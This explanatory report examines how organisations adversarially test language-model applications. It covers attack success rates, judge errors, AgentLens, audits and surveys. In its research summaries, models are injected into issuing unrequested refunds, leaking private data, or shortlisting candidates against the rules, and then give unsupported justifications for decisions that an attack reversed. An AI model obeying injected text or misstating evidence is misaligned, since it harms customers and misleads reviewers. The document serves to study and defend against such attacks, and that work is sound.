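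Other failures depend on wording, such as whether the assistant promised a refund or said that one might be possible. People can judge this in context, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. At 20 seconds per reply, one person would need almost 200 hours to read the replies to 35,200 prompts, so testers often use another language model as the judge. Goh and colleagues found this the most effective way to detect refusals, because their two chatbots declined requests in quite different styles. They advise organisations to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against labels from people. Microsoft's team found that model judges worked well enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where the team turned to specialists. The models available in 2026 are probably better judges than the ones Microsoft used, but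 testers still have to measure how often the judge is wrong on the application being tested.

The GovTech test treated a refusal as a safe outcome, which is a cautious rule for a chatbot but can mislead for an agent. The retailer's assistant might issue a refund and then reply that it can't issue refunds, and a judge that reads only the reply would count the attack as a failure.

Searching for keywords is even cruder. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, asked ten of Meta's Llama models whether each of 100 hostile prompts was safe. They limited each answer to ten tokens and counted it as "safe" unless it contained the word "unsafe", even if it gave no verdict. Two base models, which have had no training in following instructions, scored 0%. Shahin and Alsmadi acknowledge that this scoring rule partly explains the gap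 between the models. The 0% is therefore not a reliable measure of how well those two models recognise attacks.

Simple algebra shows how a judge's mistakes distort an attack success rate. Let p be the true rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate m is then

m = sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the judge correctly identifies 90% of successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. When attacks rarely succeed, even a few false alarms per hundred attempts outnumber the real successes. If the true rate is 40%, the measured rate is 37.8%, which is slightly too low.

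The errors also affect comparisons. If a repair cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, the rate measured by this judge falls from 7.4% to 3.9%, so an 80% reduction looks like a little under half. Testers who have estimated s and f from a sample labelled by people can correct the figure with p = (m − f)/(s − f). When the judge flags only a few successes, people can read them all, which removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the successes the judge missed.

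### What an attack success rate can tell the retailer

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>, which drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup>, or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound: if the true rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, so it takes about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the bound down to 0.1%. If the judge recognises only 70% of successes, the bound from 300 attempts rises to 1.4%.

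Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a 1% success rate matters. At 1% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. An attacker could send the retailer's support mailbox 100 emails in an afternoon. A published rate therefore means little unless the publisher also states how many attempts it allows, and a rate "within 15 attempts" can't be compared with a rate per attempt.

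Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in practice. Sending ten messages 30 times each also makes 300 attempts, but it provides little evidence about an eleventh message. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface show a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th. Presumably some of the tested situations were easy to exploit and others were very hard.

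So the 63% may be too high for an attacker who keeps sending similar messages to an assistant that resists them. It may also be far too low once an attacker finds a message that works nearly every time, because the attacker can then reuse it against every customer's account, whatever the average over all the testers' messages.

The upper bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. If all 300 attempts were English chat messages, the bound applies to English chat messages of the sort those testers write, not to emails, photographs or courier messages. If the testers divide the 300 attempts evenly among the six inputs in the map, each input gets 50, and 50 failed attempts in a row lower the upper bound only to about 6% for each input. Attackers look for kinds of attack the testers didn't think of, and no number of attempts of the old kinds can bound the success rate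 of a new one.

### Reporting, repair and retest

A useful report lets the developers reproduce each failure. OWASP asks for the steps and the observed rate, because a single pass or fail doesn't show how the model's behavior varies randomly between attempts. For the retailer, one finding might read, "In 14 of 200 attempts, an email to the support mailbox led the assistant to issue a refund that the account holder had not requested." The report should also give the model version, the date and the judge's error rates.

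OWASP recommends ranking an agent's faults by how much the agent does on its own, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. The retailer can cancel a mistaken refund but can't recall an address it has disclosed. OWASP also wants testers to list what they didn't test, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". Without that list, a reader can't tell whether an input withstood every attack or was never tested.

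Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the repairs. The retailer's developers could respond to the refund finding by adding a sentence to the system prompt or filtering emails, either of which would probably lower the attack's success rate. They could also change the code so that a refund goes through only after the logged-in customer presses a confirmation button. This would block this route for an emailed attack even when the model obeys the email, provided the code shows the customer the real amount and order.

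The retest repeats the original attacks and adds variants that the developers haven't seen, since a developer can make a test pass by blocking its exact wording. It also includes ordinary requests, to check that the repair doesn't stop honest customers from getting refunds.

The testers also need enough attempts to tell improvement from luck. A fall from 14 to two successes in 200 attempts is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from four to one could easily be. OWASP recommends running the test regularly, and at least before deployment. The retailer should also test again after changing the model, rewriting the system prompt or adding a tool, because any of these can invalidate earlier results.

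### Benchmarks, penetration tests and code review

Organisations sometimes offer other kinds of examination in place of an adversarial test. Each finds things that the others miss.

| Method | What it examines | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Usually the model alone, on a fixed set of prompts | Compares models or versions cheaply | The retailer's own tools, data and permissions, and newer attacks |
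| Ordinary penetration test | The servers, logins and code around the model | Finds outdated software and broken access checks | Hostile text that the model reads, and failures that appear only on some runs |
| Code review | Source code and settings, without running them | Finds missing checks, even in rarely used parts | Whether the model will ever take the dangerous path |
| Adversarial test | The running application, including the model | Shows what an attacker could actually achieve | Faults that none of the attempts happen to trigger |

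The Llama study shows the limits of a benchmark. It uses ten prompts for each of the ten OWASP categories and tests models outside any application. A model tested this way has no refund tool, so the excessive agency prompts can only measure whether it flags a suspicious request. The best model flagged 76% of the prompts. But every prompt was hostile, so a model that labelled everything "unsafe" would have scored 100%, even though it would block every request from the retailer's customers if used as a filter.

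Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, while people exploring a product can discover new ones. They consider the methods complementary because testers' findings can go into the next benchmark.

A team that concentrates on the model can neglect ordinary software faults. Microsoft's testers found an outdated video component in an application that used AI to process videos. An attacker could upload a malicious file and make the server send requests to internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Hostile prompts would not have revealed this fault, but a conventional penetration test might well have. OWASP recommends combining the two kinds of test for this reason.

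### Testing that starts from the code

Code review has a different problem: it produces many warnings about faults that no attacker could reach. In November 2026, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, presented a system that reads an agent's code to decide where to attack, then attacks the running agent to see which suspicions are real. It works as follows:

1. The system reads the code and configuration and draws a graph. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and the interface to the model. The edges show which component calls, controls or passes data to which.
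2. It marks possible weaknesses on the graph. Some come from public vulnerability databases, and others from an AI coding agent that scans the code with instructions based on OWASP's top ten for agentic applications. It also marks the agent's existing defences.
3. It traces paths from the places where outside text enters to sensitive operations, such as running code or writing files, and discards duplicates.
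4. For each path, a language model writes a test attack and places it in a realistic task of up to five turns.
5. The system runs the agent with its defences in place and checks whether a security violation occurs. Human experts review the findings.

Lv and colleagues applied the system to five widely used open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It marked 535 components as possibly weak, reduced these to 70 paths, and triggered 44 vulnerabilities. Twelve now have CVE numbers, the software industry's identifiers for publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes on average.

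The researchers also compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. AgentFuzz sends an agent many generated inputs (fuzzing) and looks for untrusted data reaching dangerous operations. Agent Audit reads code without running it. On Langflow, a program for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found three, and Agent Audit found none that the researchers could confirm. For instance, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as exposed passwords. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three. AgentFuzz found possible routes to dangerous operations in Aider's code, but none of the 30 starting messages it generated reached one. When the researchers removed any one of four parts of AgentLens (the weakness marks, the record of defences, the graph or the multi-turn tasks), it found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider.

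To estimate how many faults remained beyond the 44 found, the researchers tried the system on 20 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw. It found 15, with no false reports. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two when it worked alone, so its memory of public records can't easily explain the result. But the sample is small. Even if the 20 cases had been drawn at random from OpenClaw's faults, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The researchers instead chose faults that somebody had already found and that they themselves could reproduce.

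The paper's case study also shows that validating a fault doesn't establish how serious it is. In Aider, the system found that the agent would fetch an internal network address named in a project's documentation, because the code never checked where the address led. In the test, though, the user also told Aider to fetch that address, and Aider requires the user's confirmation before it fetches anything. The missing check is a real fault with a CVE number, but an outsider who could only edit the documentation would still need the user to cooperate, perhaps unknowingly.

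The retailer could use the same approach, because it has its own source code. A graph built from that code might include the gift-message field that everybody left out of the hand-drawn map. But all five main test subjects were coding agents, and Lv and colleagues caution that other kinds of agent have different tools and risks. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a customer-service assistant.

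### Microsoft's lessons, and what has changed since

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that by October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team concluded that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks typically need full access to the model's internals, which most commercial products don't offer. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses across an application. In one operation, the testers used injection to learn which internal functions existed, used a hostile document to get the application to write a program that called them, and obtained private user data.

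The team also warned against assuming that every failure involves an attacker. A customer who gets harmful content by accident is probably worse off than one who worked hard to extract it, yet most research on defences covers only deliberate attacks. Automation let the team test more widely, but people still had to choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and judge difficult replies. These are practitioners' conclusions, illustrated with five case studies. The paper doesn't report how often each technique succeeded, so readers can't tell how much better one is than another.

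The tools have matured since then. Microsoft's team relied on PyRIT, its own free framework for scripting attacks, which reached version 1.1.0 in September 2026. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products, ten of them open source. They include Nvidia's scanner garak and Promptfoo, which is now part of OpenAI. The comparison covers features and licences, not test results, so the retailer can't use it to judge which tool finds the most faults.

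AI also does more of the attacker's work. In 2024, Microsoft used models mainly to vary prompts and score replies, while AgentLens uses them to search code and plan attacks over several turns. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared human-guided AI with autonomous AI against live targets, and found that both reduced the expertise an attack requires but didn't eliminate it. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive.

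In 2025, Microsoft's team asked how testers could standardise their practices so that organisations could communicate methods and findings clearly. OWASP's AI Testing Guide and its manual partly answer this, since two suppliers can now refer to the same tests by name.

Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that most models were easy to jailbreak, which explained why real attackers rarely bothered with more demanding methods. The best models are now much harder to manipulate, as the recent results for Claude Opus 5 show, so a short test of an application built on one may well produce no successes. In 2024 a tester could often stop after finding a fault. A tester who finds nothing needs to report the number of attempts, the inputs covered and the upper bound, because otherwise the retailer can't tell whether the assistant is robust or the test was inadequate.

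### Testing can't prove that no faults remain

The main objection to adversarial testing is that it can find faults but can't prove their absence. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and an attacker needs only one harmful input that they missed. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry practice and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found little agreement on what red teaming covers, and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company could run a weak test and use the result to reassure customers, who might then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

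Practitioners largely accept the first point. Goh and colleagues say that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk, and one of Microsoft's eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They defend testing because it finds faults that developers can repair. GovTech's developers fixed problems before the public used the chatbots, and the bank Bunq corrected the flaw that a €0.02 transfer had revealed. Microsoft's team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. For the retailer, that could mean an attacker has to work for a week to get one £50 refund.

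Testers can also compare versions of an assistant. Their collection of attacks may be a poor sample of what attackers will try, but if the same attacks succeed 7% of the time against the old version and 1% against the new one, the new version is better against those attacks, and probably against similar ones. This holds only while the developers haven't tuned the assistant to the collection.

The objection applies less to the parts of an application that don't depend on the model. If the refund function rejects any amount over £50 before it contacts the payment system, a programmer can read those few lines and establish that no single call pays out more, whatever text produced it. The programmer would also see that the check doesn't stop the assistant from issuing ten refunds of £49.

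## What do audits find missing?

An auditor who asks the retailer for the results of its last adversarial test may receive nothing for several reasons. The assistant may be untested. The test may be undocumented, if a developer spent a week attacking the assistant but kept no record. Or it may be undisclosed, if the retailer has a full report but won't show it to outsiders. The auditor may also learn that no rule required a test, but somebody may have run one anyway.

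These situations look the same from outside, but only an untested assistant is evidence that adversarial testing is often absent. The evidence on this question comes from government audits, reviews of public disclosures, penetration-test records and surveys. Government auditors can demand internal documents, but they mostly check whether an organisation followed its rules and seldom attack the software. Reviewers see only what companies choose to publish. Penetration testers examine the software, but only when somebody hires them. Survey respondents can report tests that were never made public, but they can be mistaken.

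### Systems that nobody authorised

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a May 2026 inspection report by the US Department of Agriculture's internal watchdog, the USDA Office of Inspector General, covers all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. From July 2025 to March 2026, inspectors interviewed officials and compared the department's records with federal and departmental rules. They found that 73 of the 82 uses (89%) had no authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to let a system run and accept the remaining risk. The department's regulations require this decision before any IT system goes into service. Two of the nine authorised uses lacked required documents, so only seven had complete records.

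The inspectors said this happened because the department put introducing AI ahead of security and governance controls. Officials agreed with the finding and promised to have a process by the end of 2026 for assessing risk and deciding on authorisation before any AI goes onto the department's network.

An official who authorises a system normally looks at a security assessment first, so a missing authorisation makes it less likely that anyone examined the system closely. But the inspectors didn't report whether anyone had attacked these systems. Their count also doesn't separate language-model applications from other kinds of AI. It could include, for example, a program that classifies satellite images of fields and isn't open to prompt injection. Some uses may also have passed another body's assessment. In its reply to the inspectors, the department mentions FedRAMP, the US government's shared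 approval scheme for cloud services, as a case in which it wouldn't need to repeat the risk assessment.

The inspectors also chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested serious consequences for people's rights, health or access to services. For each, they asked for the review that should have decided whether the use was "high-impact", a federal label that brings extra duties, including testing before deployment. They concluded that officials "had not performed or documented" these reviews. That wording makes sense in a compliance check, because the department broke the rule either way, but it doesn't show whether anyone did the reviews. Because the inspectors picked the eight deliberately, the result can't be generalized to the other 74.

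In March 2026 the department was still exploring a contract with an outside company to test and validate AI products, and had no final date for it, which suggests that testing was limited. It probably had no department-wide testing service then, though individual teams or suppliers may have tested their own systems. The number of unauthorised systems could exceed 73, because the department compiles its inventory by asking the owners of AI systems to report them once a year, and the inspectors couldn't verify that the list was complete.

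### When no rule calls for a test

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former service members, gives its staff two general chat tools that may handle patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined both. The inspectors gathered evidence between October 2025 and February 2026 and published their findings in June.

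Staff were using the tools for clinical work. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an internal prompt-sharing application and classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. The department had no way to measure how common such use was.

VA hadn't classed either tool as high-impact, so the federal duty to test before deployment didn't apply to them. It did apply to Ambient AI Scribe, a product on trial at VA that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The inspectors pointed out that most of the clinical prompts given to the chat tools were for similar work. The testing requirement could therefore depend on which product a doctor used, even for the same kind of note about the same kind of patient.

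VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines, and that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text that may go into a patient's record. They also found that the leaders had prioritized quick access. One leader cited guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors acknowledged that this was consistent with the federal memorandum's instruction to remove bureaucratic obstacles. The same memorandum calls for precautions in proportion to the risk.

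The VA Office of Inspector General concluded that the department had provided the tools for clinical use "without implementing oversight or safeguards". This comes closer than the agriculture inspection to a finding that nobody tested the tools. VA's promise to introduce performance assessments before deployment, with a target date of April 2027, also suggests that nobody did. The inspectors established that no rule required a test, but they don't report whether VA's developers or Microsoft had run one.

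The inspectors were mainly worried about ordinary mistakes, and the missing requirement also wasn't specifically for an adversarial test. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. A team could measure such errors thoroughly without showing the model a hostile document.

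Hostile documents may pose a greater risk now than during the review, when neither tool could search the web. VA later reported that it had enabled web search in Copilot Chat, so any earlier tests of indirect injection would need to be repeated.

Monitoring was also weak. VA's patient-safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, but the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. That is poor evidence that the tools caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't identify which records a chat tool had helped to write. If a chat tool put the wrong drug in a note, staff would probably report it as a medication error. After the inspectors issued an early warning in January 2026, VA started work on adding an AI category.

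### Taking the supplier's word

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found security and privacy documents missing from the province's purchase of AI scribes for doctors and other health workers. The audit covers January to November 2025. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had approved 20 vendors, all of which declared that they had the necessary documents. Eleven of them submitted no independent security audit or certification, and five submitted no assessments of threats and privacy risks.

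Those declarations may have been true. The bidding rules let vendors give a date for supplying their security documents instead of submitting them with the bid. The auditors criticized Supply Ontario for relying mainly on vendors' statements about themselves, which allowed vendors to overstate their compliance. The finding concerns evidence the buyer never saw, so it doesn't establish what the vendors had or hadn't tested.

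Even the missing certificates wouldn't have shown whether anyone had done adversarial testing. One accepted document was a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls over data work as intended. The report can be entirely favourable even if nobody has tried to manipulate the model. Supply Ontario's evaluators checked whether these reports arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether they covered AI risks. Neither the scoring criteria nor the auditors' recommendations mention prompt injection, although a scribe turns anything said in the consulting room into text that a model reads.

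To test the products' accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the speakers had said. All 20 approved products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

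The buyer approved the products despite documented test results that showed serious faults. These results had little effect on who won approval because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 available points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). No criterion had its own pass mark, so a bidder could score zero for accuracy, security controls and protection against bias and still collect up to 407 points, above the 371 it needed. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

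Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give security, accuracy and bias more weight. It also said all current scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 report.

The auditors describe one adversarial test, but it was of facial recognition, not a language model. Ontario plans to let residents prove their identity by video, and in 2023 the supplier tested whether impostors could fool the system. The test covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the responsible ministry hadn't challenged this and other gaps in the supplier's test reports. Even with a test report, a buyer needs someone who can judge whether the test was adequate.

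Reliance on suppliers seems to be common outside government too. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, described a survey of 450 security professionals for Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. In that survey, 86% of organisations deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing. The figure isn't limited to AI tools, and suppliers may have tested some of the tools without giving buyers proof.

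### Tests that outsiders can't see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies disclose about 30 widely used AI agents, as the agents stood on 31 December 2025. They include chat products such as ChatGPT Agent, browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and platforms that businesses use to build their own agents. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% of the companies replied in some form, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

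The audit found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Three agents (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex) had documented third-party tests, and the other four fall into neither group. Only four of the 30 had a system card (a developer's published account of a product's risks and evaluations) that covered the agent itself and not only the underlying model.

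These figures measure what companies have made public. In the index, "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed something was absent. They didn't attack any of the agents, and they acknowledge that companies may have internal evaluations that the index misses. The index therefore doesn't prove that the 25 agents marked "None found" went untested.

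HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, says in its documents that the security firm Packetlabs ran a penetration test of Breeze, HubSpot's platform for building agents. HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so customers and other outsiders can't tell whether the testers tried to inject instructions or only looked for outdated software.

Eighteen of the 30 agents have bug bounties or other channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, which is another reason for caution. These programmes invite people to attack a product, or at least accept reports from those who do. They don't guarantee that anyone skilled has tried, and the reports often stay private. But they make it likely that well-meaning outsiders had attacked at least one of the 25 agents without published safety results.

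The researchers also recorded what companies disclose about defences. Seven agents had documented protection against prompt injection, and nine had no documented guardrails. Ten showed users a detailed record of the agent's actions, six showed a summary of its reasoning, and twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Disclosure was worst among the business platforms, where 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Many of these platforms leave safeguards to the customer who builds the agent. The retailer would have to do much of the testing if it built its assistant on one of them.

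Staufer and colleagues don't establish why companies publish so little. Companies had published capability results for nine agents, often without matching safety results, and the researchers suspect a mild form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles and only selected evidence. Companies may also fear helping attackers, but they can report how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded without describing any of them. The index focuses on prominent products and leaves out specialised ones, so it offers little guidance about a typical retailer's support assistant. It is also almost a year old, and companies may have published more since.

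### What penetration testers find, and how much gets repaired

Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) draws on records of actual tests of its customers' language-model applications between 2022 and early 2025. Testers rated 32% of their findings as high or critical risk, and customers had resolved only 21% of those. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 16,500 Cobalt tests of all kinds at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. High-risk findings again made up 32% of findings in AI and language-model tests, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings in AI and language-model tests, up from 21% in the earlier report.

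The 32% is a share of faults, not of applications. Cobalt's press release *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) blurs this by attributing the serious rating to 32% of tests. If testers find 100 faults in ten applications and 32 are serious, all 32 might be in two applications, or every application might have some. The percentage also depends on the number of minor faults. A support assistant with 25 faults, eight of them serious, has a higher share (32%) than an ordinary website with 100 faults, 12 of them serious, but the website has more serious faults. The published comparison shows that a fault in a language-model application is more likely to be serious, but not how many such applications have a serious fault.

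Many of the faults weren't specific to language models. In 2024, SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's language-model tests, at 19.4%. Prompt injection accounted for 11.5% and stored cross-site scripting for 9.7%. These figures suggest that the report from a language-model penetration test could be largely about conventional web security. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection had risen to 37.6%. The applications may have changed, or testers may now look harder for prompt injection or label their findings differently.

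Customers fixed a much smaller share of these faults than of others. By 2026 they had resolved 38.4% of high-risk AI findings, compared with 77.3% for application programming interfaces, the connections through which programs exchange data. Cobalt says that two high-risk AI faults remain for every one a customer fixes, but its percentages give a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The AI rate rose substantially from 21%, but both reports pool several years of tests, so part of the rise may come from customers repairing old faults.

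In 2025 Cobalt blamed the low repair rate on a shortage of expertise, pressure to release products quickly, and security teams that heard about projects too late. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributed most of the problem to faults within the models, which customers often can't fix (*One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). That is plausible for some prompt injections, but customers can add a confirmation step before refunds or parameterise their database queries without the model supplier's help. A breakdown of the unrepaired faults by type would show how much of the low repair rate his explanation accounts for.

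The average time customers took to resolve a high-risk AI fault rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt interprets this as a good sign, saying that customers who used to fix only the easy faults were now attempting harder ones. The rising repair rate fits that explanation, but customers may instead have become slower.

Cobalt sells these tests and benefits when readers conclude that they need one. Its records cover only its own customers' applications, all of which had at least one test, so they can't show what share of applications had none. Customers who pay for a test may be more careful than other companies, or may have had a particular reason to worry. The records can support a criticism of how companies fix the flaws that tests find. Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026) makes the same criticism in its summary, which says that most organisations test but far fewer are set up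 to fix what they find.

### Why 95% of firms can say they tested

The strongest evidence against the claim that testing is often absent also comes from Cobalt. In April 2025 the company announced that 95% of firms in its survey, conducted by Emerald Research, had performed penetration tests on their generative AI applications in the previous year. If the figure is even roughly right, few of these firms had done no testing.

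Cobalt also reported in 2025 that only 66% of organisations regularly carried out security assessments, including penetration tests, of products that use generative AI. (One heading in the report reverses the figure and says that only one-third test regularly.) Both the 66% and the 95% can be correct, since a firm that tested only once, before a launch, counts towards the 95% but not the 66%. Because applications keep changing, the 66% is probably the better guide to whether the latest version has been tested.

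The 95% figure can also be consistent with the government audits and the agent index, because the survey asked about firms, while the agriculture inspectors counted individual AI uses. If every firm ran ten language-model applications and 95% of firms tested exactly one, those firms could truthfully say that they tested, even though 90.5% of all the applications would be untested. Cobalt's announcement doesn't give the wording of the question, so readers can't tell whether a firm had to test all its applications or only one to answer yes.

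The survey covered security professionals, so it probably missed organisations too small to employ any, such as a small shop that adds a ready-made chatbot to its website. The government audits cover public bodies and their suppliers. None of the samples represents all organisations that use language models, and they overlap too little for their findings to contradict each other directly.

The word "test" is also ambiguous, because a firm can honestly report a penetration test that included no attacks on the model. Penetration-test reports are usually confidential, so a firm could have an excellent one and still count as undisclosed in a review like the agent index. Ontario's scribe vendors might all have been among the 95% and still failed to give Supply Ontario the documents it asked for.

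Some respondents may have been wrong or given the answer that sounded better. In the 2026 survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairing faults, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the repairs agreed, according to the Cyentia Institute. Answers about testing could also vary with the respondent's job.

Results for single industries need even more caution. Cobalt reported that only 33% of respondents in education tested regularly. Its other percentages for that industry are 67% and 100%, so all of these figures could have come from as few as three respondents.

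Some organisations don't know whether they have had a security incident involving a language model. In 2026, according to Cobalt, about one in five organisations reported one in the past year, another 18% were unsure, and 19% preferred not to answer. Of the confirmed incidents, 44% came from employees using AI tools that their employer hadn't approved, so testing the organisation's own products wouldn't have prevented them.

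Together, the survey results cast doubt on the claim that most firms with a security team never test their language-model applications. Many tests may still be occasional, cover only some applications, or leave out attacks on the model. No government audit discussed here collected the information needed to tell whether this is the case.

### A hiring application tested directly

In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb attack a résumé screener and report the results. They describe their work as an audit of whether AI hiring systems are ready for use, but they built the screener themselves, so it wasn't an outside examination of a product in service. They ran the screener with four open-weight models on synthetic résumés for 14 jobs.

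In one set of tests, an unauthorized user asked the screener to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the model had only the hiring rule, it complied about 65% of the time. Telling the model either that no user could change the rule or which users could reduced this to about 6%. Marking the user's text as separate from the developer's instructions brought it down to about 1%.

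With both controls in place, the screener still carried out every authorised request on three of the four models.

In other tests, the candidate put hostile instructions in the résumé. Three of the four models frequently followed them when the screener had no protection. Roy and colleagues summarise the effect of separating résumé text from instructions as a drop in successful attacks from about 96% to below 6%, but results varied greatly between models. GPT-OSS-120B showed no successful attacks once the prompt included a simple warning, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the embedded instructions when the researchers added both a warning and special marking. An employer that copied the defence without testing it on its own model could be badly wrong about how well it was protected.

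The researchers then compared the screener's decisions with its stated reasons. They examined 2,191 cases in which the screener's normal decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed the decision in 93 of these, and in all 93 the justification had a new fault, such as a claim, unsupported by the résumé, that the candidate met a requirement. Among the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, only eight had a new fault. This result is partly expected, because it is hard to defend an unjustified decision without misstating the evidence or contradicting it. It still suggests that a reviewer who compares reasons with résumés could catch some successful attacks.

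The study used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined candidate might adapt an attack after seeing it fail. It also does not cover how many employers test their screeners. But it shows that an auditor could ask for much more than a certificate. Someone with access to a working screener could run similar tests before an employer relies on it, and report a separate attack success rate for each source of hostile text.

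### What each source establishes

| Source | Testing | Input validation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA Office of Inspector General | 73 of 82 AI uses lacked authorisation; whether anyone attacked them is unknown | No finding about hostile text | The 73 were missing from the department's security-tracking system |
| VA Office of Inspector General | No rule required a test of two chat tools; somebody may have run one anyway | No finding about hostile text | Safety reports had no AI category, and VA couldn't identify records written with AI |
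| Auditor General of Ontario | All 20 scribes made errors in accuracy tests; 11 vendors supplied no independent security audit; adversarial tests of the scribes are unknown | No finding about hostile text; nothing stopped government staff from uploading personal data to AI websites | The ministry could see which AI websites staff visited, but not what they uploaded |
| Staufer and colleagues | 25 of 30 agents had no published internal safety results and 23 had no third-party testing information; private tests may exist | Seven agents had documented defences against prompt injection; nine had no documented guardrails | Ten agents showed detailed records of their actions; twelve offered little or no usage monitoring |
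| Cyentia Institute and Cobalt, test records | Tests took place, and customers resolved 38% of high-risk AI findings; the share of applications without a test is unknown | Prompt injection was a frequent finding, but the records give no success rate for any defence | No measurement |
| Cobalt, surveys | 95% of firms reported a test in the past year and 66% reported regular tests; the scope of the tests is unknown | No measurement | 18% didn't know whether they had suffered an incident |
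| Roy and colleagues | Direct attacks on a screener that the researchers built; no evidence about employers' habits | Permission rules and marked text greatly reduced successful attacks, but not for every model | Every reversed decision had a faulty justification that a reviewer might notice |

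## Who is required to test, and why is testing left out?

Few organisations are legally required to attack their own language-model application before releasing it. The clearest such requirement, in the EU's AI Act, applies to companies that make the most capable models, not to businesses that build products on them. Other rules require testing but not specifically adversarial testing, recommend adversarial testing without requiring it, or apply only once somebody has classified the application as risky. Auditors therefore have to check whether a rule uses "must" or "shall", which state requirements, or "should", which states a recommendation.

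### The "high-impact" label in the US government

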